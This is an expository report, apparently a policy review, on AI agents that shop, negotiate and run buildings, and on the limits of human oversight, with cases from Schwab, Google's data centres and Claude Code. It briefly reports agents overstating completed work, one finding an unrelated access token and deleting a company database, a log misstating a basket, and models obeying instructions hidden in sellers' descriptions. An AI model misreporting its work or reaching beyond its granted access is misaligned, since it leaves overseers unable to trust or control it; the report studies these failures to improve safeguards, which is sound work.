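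One cause may be that agents rarely waited to compare offers. They took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or prices. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions could often capture all of GPT-4o's payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick.

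Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. This follows from the experiment's design, which measured the competence of agents that had no incentive to be disloyal. Each agent had instructions to get its customer the best result, and no business offered it a commission.

Project Deal did the same with real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or Claude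 Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, got worse terms than those represented by Opus, who also completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Agents may have picked their deals differently, so the averages could somewhat overstate the gap.

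The employees did not seem to notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. A larger sample might have shown some awareness, but the survey showed participants their results from all four markets, while an ordinary customer would see only one.

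Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to sales or prices, though the agents did follow instructions. A man called Rowan asked his to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout. It also told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, which a good human negotiator would have kept quiet. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can infer what buyers would pay from how those buyers describe themselves to their agents.

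The company that supplies an agent usually decides which model runs it and how much reasoning it does. If the company picks a cheaper, less capable model to save money and the customer pays more for a bike as a result, the agent's poorer performance reflects a conflict of interest between the company and the customer.

### Schwab's cash

Financial regulation addressed conflicts of this kind long before language models existed. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires competent advice that suits the client. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's, and requires them to disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Both duties also apply to a firm whose advice comes from a robo-adviser, a program that spreads a client's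 money across investments and keeps the mix in balance.

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee, but Schwab made money from the cash in clients' portfolios. It moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews's *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found otherwise, and its head of enforcement said the amount depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". In *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the SEC states that Schwab's own data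 showed that holding this much cash would earn clients less under most market conditions, for the same risk.

Suppose a client invests $100,000 and the program keeps $20,000 of it in cash. If the bank lends that cash at 3% and pays the client 0.5%, Schwab earns $500 a year. That equals a 0.5% advisory fee on the full $100,000, but the client believes the service is free.

Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total included about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. As far as the SEC's account shows, the program worked as Schwab designed it and followed its clients' instructions. The conflict of interest came from one setting that people at Schwab had chosen.

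The SEC accused Schwab of misleading its clients. The remedies it announced included hiring a consultant to review the robo-adviser's disclosures and marketing, but did not limit how much cash the portfolios could hold. A firm could probably offer the same portfolio today if it explained plainly what the cash costs clients and who profits from it.

### Extending the duty to shopping agents

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants should be held to a duty of loyalty. It mainly discusses developers who profit from keeping users engaged, but its reasoning also applies to commissions. It argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty even if it causes no harm, and that correcting the assistant's answers does not cure the breach, because the developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision.

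That suits shopping, where harm is hard to prove, even if it sounds severe. Schwab could compare the returns of portfolios with more and less cash, but shopping has no single right product, as Allouah and colleagues note. In Li's headphone example, two shoppers with opposite needs give the same answer to the same question, so an auditor who read the whole conversation could not tell which of them got the wrong pair. The auditor could check for a commission, though, because it is written in a contract.

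Disclosure, the usual remedy, carries over less well. US advisers can deal with many conflicts of interest by disclosing them, but labels did not significantly protect the book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' study, and someone who delegates a whole purchase may never see a label. A rule on how providers earn money would probably work better. A 10% commission on every flight pays $135 for a $1,350 ticket and $60 for a $600 one, so it rewards the more expensive choice. A flat fee per booking removes that incentive, though it rewards booking something over nothing. Hiding the sponsor's identity from the software that makes the final choice is not enough, because Li's recommender was never told who the sponsor was.

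There are reasons not to extend the duty to shopping agents. Commissions pay for services that shoppers get free, and compliance costs that are justified for someone's life savings may not be justified for toothpaste. View from the Wing considers it unremarkable that a model follows a company's commercial instructions, and calls for evidence that real products steer people. However, Schwab's clients also thought their service was free, and Schwab had data, which they had not seen, showing that it was not.

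Wu and colleagues rely on consumer protection law instead. The US Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive practices, and they argue that an agent that hides a sponsorship or price might break it. They also want companies to test each model before it carries advertising. This approach doesn't depend on a special relationship between agent and shopper, so it covers more companies. However, a truthful question that leaves out the feature a shopper cares about might well be legal.

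The duty fits best where an independent agent is authorised to choose and pay, and earns a commission from sellers, because the shopper relies on its judgement much as an investor relies on an adviser's. An agent owned by a retailer is more like a shop assistant, and customers don't expect a shop assistant to send them to a cheaper rival. Bansal and colleagues, for example, class Amazon's Rufus among the agents that help businesses answer customers' questions.

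A retailer's agent is no longer comparable to a shop assistant once the shopper gives it a mandate, such as "reorder the best-value detergent every month". It is then spending the shopper's money on the shopper's behalf while its owner profits from the sale. The law of human agents generally lets one person act for both sides only if both knowingly agree. A workable rule for retailers would require the agent to pick what is best for the shopper from the shop's own stock, regardless of the shop's margins, and to make clear that it does not look elsewhere. This matters more if the retailer also blocks outside agents, as some banks may for commercial reasons, because shoppers who want to delegate would then have only the shop's own agent.

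## Agents that operate buildings

A building agent's principal is usually the owner, who pays the energy bill. Tenants, staff and visitors may have to sit in the cold or breathe stale air, and few of them had any say in whether to use the agent. An agent can therefore act entirely in the owner's interest and still save money by making conditions worse for the people inside.

Facility management is the work of keeping a building usable. It includes heating and cooling, finding faults, issuing work orders (written instructions to inspect or repair something), managing contractors, and buying parts and services. Owners can hand each of these jobs to an agent, but the public evidence on how well agents do them is very uneven.

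| Job | What an agent might do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | Choose temperatures, water flows and how many machines run | Live trials, plus sellers' own figures |
| Fault detection | Notice that a chiller is losing efficiency | Mostly tests on old data |
| Work orders | Write, rank and close repair requests | Benchmarks in simulated settings |
| Contractors and purchasing | Book a repair firm or order a pump | Almost none for buildings; the shop experiments come closest |

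### Set points

Most large buildings have a building management system (BMS), a computer network that reads the sensors and runs the fans, pumps and valves. People control it mainly through set points, which are target values such as 22°C in a meeting room. A local controller opens and closes valves to keep the room near that temperature, much as a thermostat does at home.

Much of the energy goes into the chiller plant, which makes cold water to cool the building's air. Engineers usually program the BMS with fixed rules for the plant, such as when to start a second chiller. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain that such rules are rarely close to optimal because the best combination of set points changes with the weather, the demand for cooling and the wear on the machines. An agent replaces some of the rules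 by picking new set points every few minutes, while the local controllers still make the fast adjustments.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

The founding case began as a system that gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would push the plant past its limits.

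In a live test, following the advice cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%. For a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save roughly 1.6% of total electricity. This is a lot of money at Google's scale, but a much smaller percentage than the 40% in the title.

The operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they told DeepMind that carrying it out took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly. On Mills's scale, the operators went roughly from approvers to observers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the new arrangement. Every five minutes the system reads the sensors, and its networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the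 combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits, and sends it to the data centre to carry out. Eight safeguards surround this loop:

1. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones.
2. Two checks follow. The system compares its choice with limits that the operators wrote, and the control system at the data centre then compares the instructions with limits of its own.
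3. Software continuously monitors whether the plant stays within its safety limits.
4. If the AI breaches a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
5. The switch happens smoothly, because a sudden change could upset the equipment.
6. The cloud system and the data centre stay in constant contact.
7. Ordinary on-site rules stand ready to run the plant whenever AI control ends.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time, and their commands take precedence.

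The data centre's own check in the second safeguard is a hard limit, since it runs outside the agent and applies regardless of what the agent decides. The seventh safeguard is easy to overlook, but it is needed because a data centre still has to be cooled after someone switches off the AI. When Summer Yue shut down the agent in her inbox, nothing else had to happen.

Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though Google had deliberately narrowed the system's operating range. Gamble and Gao compared these results with the plant's past performance, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain. The 2016 figure remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites.

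### Trials in two commercial buildings

Ordinary buildings are harder to cool efficiently than data centres, because demand rises and falls as people come and go. Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested an agent at a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, when one controller's choices could still affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex.

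This is much better evidence than a comparison with last year's bills. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the agent was measured against a stronger baseline than it would find in most buildings. Savings were smaller in hot weather, when the machines run near capacity and the agent has few choices to make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two field experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout.

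The agent had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on what the sensors would read as a result. Software can enforce a limit on an action with certainty, for example by ruling out any chiller set point above 52°F (11°C). It cannot guarantee a result, such as supply water no warmer than 45°F (7°C), because that also depends on the weather and the machines. The agent therefore used ten neural networks to predict the result of each possible action, and kept only actions for which

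μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and u is the limit. Suppose the networks predict 44.6°F on average, with a σ of 0.5. The sum is 45.1, so the agent rejects the action even though the average prediction is within the limit. In practice the agent met these limits about as often as Trane's rules did, which was most of the time.

Trane's rules took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by too much or had no action that the limits allowed, and a person had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The limits did sometimes contradict one another. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw it, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. The traveller who forgot to mention connection times had the same difficulty stating every requirement beforehand.

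### What companies have deployed since

Commercial products have followed the Google system and the two trials. At the start of 2025, Trane bought BrainBox AI, a Montréal company whose software adjusts heating and cooling. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that the companies' network connects more than 68,000 buildings, though an agent does not necessarily control every connected building. In October 2026, Honeywell introduced agents that coordinate actions across a building's systems, and Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports a pilot at an NVIDIA campus.

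Noda, a Washington start-up with a portfolio of 1,200 buildings, goes further and says its platform finds, fixes and verifies problems without human intervention, according to *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026). Software can correct a bad schedule, but physical repairs such as replacing a worn bearing still need a mechanic. Noda's chief executive, Kate Henningsen, told Russo that staff carry out only 15% of the work that AI recommends. She later gave the same percentage for filling vacancies, so the figure may be a mix-up. The savings figures for all these products come from the companies that sell them.

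Careful results from one building are also weak evidence of how a controller will perform in another. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) report that most controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. Their competition, which runs until January 2027, tests whether a single controller can run simulated buildings it was not trained on.

### Language models in the plant room

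Language models can use information that numerical controllers cannot, such as manuals, repair histories and the cryptic names that installers give to sensors. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They judged none ready for industry to adopt, three close to ready, and 63 fit only for research. Only four studies reached a pilot, and 12 of the 15 on heating and cooling control used only simulation.

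Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the review provides little evidence of what the strongest current models can do. But a better model would not make up for the lack of field tests. The prototypes also lack independent sensor watchdogs and fixed backup controllers, whereas Google's system had on-site rules to fall back on in 2018.

Two of the four pilot papers describe the same office. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose set points for seven air-conditioning units in a rented office in Yokohama, where about 19 people worked. Every two hours the model received temperatures, a description of where people sat, and their comfort votes on a scale from −3 to +3. An early experiment had produced inconsistent answers, so the researchers ran the model ten times for each decision and used the most common answer.

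Energy use fell by up to 47.92% and comfort improved by up to 26.36%. These are best-case figures from one room, and Sawada and Mizuno work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners. The model's instructions gave a permitted range of 18 to 26°C, but this was not a hard limit, so the system relied on people to check the settings.

### AssetOpsBench

IBM researchers built *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) to test agents on maintenance. They spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units. The agents could consult 2.3 million sensor readings, a list of ways the equipment fails, and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use for a particular week. The chiller had been off for days, so the right answer is that there is not enough data.

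No model completed more than 70% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 65% when a coordinating agent called specialist agents step by step, but only 38% when it had to plan all the steps first. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 59% to 66% once the specialists could ask clarifying questions. Llama 4 Maverick also graded the answers, so its one-point lead over GPT-4.1 means little.

Small models did poorly on work orders. Granite 3.3 8B solved 2 of 36 work-order tasks and Llama 3.3 70B solved 7, although each solved 18 of the 22 tasks about how equipment fails. The errors that Patel and colleagues found in 881 runs included 160 cases of poor recovery from errors and 122 of overstated completion, in which the agent reports more than it has done. A building owner would notice a failed recovery sooner than a false report that someone had repaired a pump.

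The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) finds that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources, and tracing relationships between equipment that are not stated in any document. Current models would probably beat the 2025 scores. But the tasks run in a simulated environment, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent can deal with a contractor who arrives late or sends an inflated invoice.

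### Hard cases for a safe operating range

A safe operating range is the set of conditions under which an agent may run a building without human approval. It combines limits on the agent's actions with limits on the results. Owners need one for the same reason that trading firms cap their algorithms' orders, but the range can fail even when the agent stays within it.

**A faulty sensor.** Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted, stuck at one value or gave impossible readings. In one case the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply water to 45°F as intended. If the supply sensor had been the faulty one and read 2°F too low, the agent would have delivered water at 47°F while every record showed that it kept to the limit. A second sensor that the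 agent does not use for control would reveal the discrepancy.

**An occupant's health.** A temperature range that suits most people can harm someone who is ill. Heat can worsen the symptoms of multiple sclerosis, but a comfort vote of +3 (hot) is the same whether it comes from someone with the disease or from a colleague in a thick jumper. Someone who knows about the illness has to set a separate limit for that room, and the agent must not be able to relax it.

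*As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) describes a project at a children's hospital system. R-Zero, which sells the software, reduced ventilation when few people were present and reported that all occupants were satisfied with the temperature. This does not show whether the air was good enough, since patients can be comfortable in air that carries an infection. The company also reported saving 23,000 kWh, or 30%, which implies earlier use of about 77,000 kWh. That is far too little to heat, cool and ventilate a 521,000-square-foot building for a year, so the measurements must have covered a short period or a small part of the building.

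**Energy against comfort.** Goldfeder and colleagues score each five-minute step as

r = 0.6p − 0.2c − 0.2e

where p is zero when every occupied room is comfortable and negative otherwise, c is the energy cost and e is the carbon emitted. One point of discomfort therefore counts as much as three points of energy cost. Crowded rooms also count for more than nearly empty ones, so a night guard alone on a floor has little influence on the score. The simulator protects the guard's air in another way. It keeps ventilation dampers at least 10% open and allows at most 70% of the air to recirculate, whatever the controller requests.

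Luo and colleagues' agent minimised energy use within fixed limits and received no reward for extra comfort. Such an agent tends to settle at the edge of its allowed range. If a manager sets a maximum of 26°C intended only for emergencies, the building may stay at 26°C all summer, so each limit should be a condition that people could tolerate all day.

**The fire system.** The owner can deny the agent access to the fire alarm, but the alarm also affects the ventilation the agent controls. When an alarm sounds, many buildings stop their ventilation fans or close dampers to keep smoke from spreading through the ducts. An agent that restarted the fans to cool the building would undo this, so the fire system must be able to override the building management system (BMS), and no command from the agent should reach the fire system. Telling the agent to stay away from the fire system is not enough,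 because an agent can find credentials by itself. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the access token it needed in an unrelated file.

Agents can also affect fire safety through work orders. An agent that reports unfinished work as complete could close the ticket for a dead smoke detector, so a qualified person should close such tickets. Keeping agents separate from fire safety systems may become harder, as Honeywell's new AI-powered building range includes fire and life safety products, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026).

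### The duty for safety in England and Wales

The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 gives the main fire safety duty to a "responsible person", which can be a company. In a workplace this is the employer, if the employer has any control over the premises. Elsewhere it is generally whoever controls the premises for a business, or else the owner. In an office tower, each tenant would normally be responsible for its own floors and the landlord for shared areas such as the stairs. The responsible person must assess the fire risk and keep alarms and other safety equipment working.

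Handing control to an agent does not transfer this duty, because software is neither a person nor a company. But a company whose contract makes it responsible for maintenance or safety also has duties under the Order, to the extent of that contract. A provider that agreed to look after the alarms would share the duty, while one that only supplied cooling software probably would not. The responsible person still has the duty in either case.

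Taking all reasonable precautions and exercising all due diligence is a defence to most offences under the Order. An employer cannot use the mistake of an employee, or of a safety assistant it appointed, as a defence. The Order has no equivalent rule for software, so we can only infer how a court would treat an agent's mistake. The court would probably look at how the owner chose, limited and checked the agent. Records of safeguards like Google's would help the owner far more than a seller's promise that the product needs no human intervention.

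The Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 require enough fresh air, a reasonable indoor temperature during working hours and, where health or safety makes it necessary, a device that warns people when the ventilation fails. These duties bind the employer and, to the extent of their control, anyone else who controls the workplace. A landlord whose agent let too little fresh air into an office to save energy would therefore be in breach even if the software was defective, though the landlord might recover some of the cost through its contract or product liability law.

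## Human oversight, hard limits and stopping an agent

To show that it took proper care with a cooling agent, a landlord can point to the people who supervised the agent and the limits it ran under. Supervision and limits protect a building in different ways, and recent experiments suggest that people are much weaker supervisors than they believe.

Oversight is the ability to see what an agent is doing, understand it, and change it in time to matter. Losing any one of these means losing control. Summer Yue saw and understood that an agent was deleting her mail, but she could not stop it until she reached her computer. Nobody at PocketOS saw an agent delete the company's database, which took nine seconds. Someone who clicks "approve" on a command they cannot read can stop it, but has no basis for deciding whether they should.

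An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. With monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Review comes afterwards, when people can at most repair the damage and change the settings. With a hard limit, a system outside the agent refuses the act, so nobody has to intervene at the time. A shop's refund agent could work under all four. A manager approves any refund over £200, a colleague watches refunds come through on a screen, an accountant checks a sample on Monday, and the payment company refuses to send more than £2,000 a day, even if the other three are absent or rushed.

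### The case for asking first

The best argument for approval steps is that people know things their mandates leave out, such as how much time the traveller flying to San Diego needs to change planes. Asking them is also a minor inconvenience compared with an action that nobody can undo.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval step in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents. In "user confirmation", the person accepts or rejects a proposed action. In "return of control", they can change its details or add information before it goes ahead, so the traveller could have asked for a later connection without starting again.

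Asking the user to confirm in the middle of a task can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the timing as a scheduling problem. Each question takes the user a moment, but an unnoticed error can force the agent to redo everything since the last check. The paper's model places questions where they should save more time than they take. For an agent that books a train, then a hotel, then a restaurant, a good point is after the train, because a wrong date there makes the later bookings wrong too. In an experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster with questions at the chosen points than with one confirmation at the end, and 81% preferred the questions at the chosen points. The experiment measured time spent on repairable mistakes, so it may understate the value of asking before a payment.

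Supervisors can also notice tricks that agents fall for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. When they told an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator, it also agreed to personalised advertising, which it took to be a condition of subscribing. People who could watch and override an agent avoided more tricks than the agent did alone. But supervising took mental effort and narrowed their attention, and they still fell for some designs.

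### Habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask for approval of every file change and command. Many users stopped reading the requests or turned them off. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 study by Anthropic of how people use the agent. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figure passes 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between two user messages.

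Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent. That may be sensible, but the figures don't measure how many harmful acts the interruptions prevented. Someone who approves every step can refuse at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions were probably happier with the agent to begin with. Monitoring also gets harder as the work gets longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

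Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show how well users review requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. The article also describes an experiment that provides much better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

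Anthropic put the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The tired testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells this product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. Low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session. However, testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

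People look harder at some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over taste and not danger. Still, users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns something they have an opinion on.

Users often cannot judge an agent's individual requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, usually to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

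### What careful reviewers miss

Clearer requests help, but less than one might hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. The requests were in plain language, and 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on every action, others only on those a model referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones, and the rest set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

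The table gives the share of participants who approved each excessive action when the system asked them.

| Excessive action | Asked about everything | Model refers some actions | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
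| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Participants who wrote their own rules stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed the decision, and they approved two-thirds of the requests that followed. The table slightly overstates the difference, because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so do not appear in the last column. Yan doesn't establish why the rule-writers were more lenient. Setting a rule may have made them feel that the checking was already done. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

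Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since many people would welcome a call to the airport. The money was also imaginary, and Yan recruited extra people for only the rules group to even out the numbers, which weakens the comparison. But 60% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants answered 18 questions in everyday words, while many of Anthropic's testers worked through dozens of technical commands. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to this difference in tasks.

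Expertise also helps people catch an agent's mistakes, but experts still miss many. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent that sometimes produced a subtly wrong program. These programs passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

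Participants caught half of the hidden defects when the agent's previous program had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came between the failure and the defect. The sample is tiny and comes from six people, but the result fits the complaint that vigilance fades as soon as things go well. The detection rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did, though practice may explain part of that rise. A company could still easily copy the method by slipping known errors into the queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

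Review after the act is also weak because reviewers tend to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items in the basket when it held only two. When people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then tested a new display with twelve people, setting out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It made them faster at finding errors but not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. It would be safer for reviewers to check the basket, the bank statement or the room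 temperature than to rely on a better-written log.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents weakens with time. They draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. An accounts clerk who has approved an agent's invoices for three years may no longer know what a suspicious one looks like. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how quickly people who oversee service agents lose these skills. They recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practising the underlying work, though a household can do little of this.

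### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a company's agent asks for approval 200 times a day, 1% of the requests are harmful, and the reviewer catches half of those. Two harmful requests arrive each day and one gets through. In general, the number that get through is

N × h × (1 − c)

where N is the number of requests, h the harmful share and c the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, 1.7 would get through each day. The company could easily overlook this, because the reviewer who catches half is right about 199 requests out of 200. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right about 198.

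Reviewing 200 requests at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, and that a system which asks five times a day can be safer than one that asks five hundred times. Whether it is safer depends on which requests it sends to the reviewer. Suppose two requests a day are harmful, and a filter sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest, which include 90% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer, who now has time to read, catches 80% of those, then 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 harmful requests are caught and about 0.56 get through, roughly half as many as before. If the filter picks out only half of the harmful requests, one a day still gets through even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

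Hard limits reduce the size of the harm instead. If the bank refuses any payment over £100, the one bad payment a day costs at most £100. The company could still lose £36,500 a year, so it would want a limit on the weekly total as well.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to combine limits with approvals. A service outside the agent examines each action and permits it, denies it or sends it for review. It checks the agent's access rights, the owner's rules and the other site's description of what the action does, then applies the strictest result. A manager can therefore approve a refund that the owner's rules send for review, but cannot approve one above the agent's authorised amount. This prevents a tired reviewer from approving the worst cases.

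Hard limits take work to maintain. Claude Code can run in a "sandbox", an environment that blocks access to everything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to reach. Auto mode avoids that labour, but it is not a hard limit, because a model judges each action and will sometimes judge wrongly.

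### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock markets have more experience than any other business with software that acts too fast for anyone to approve each action. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, which did not involve AI, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

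Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to halt Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked, so nobody noticed that the switch would start Power Peg on the eighth.

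On the morning of 1 August, between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and, without a working counter, kept trading after they were filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

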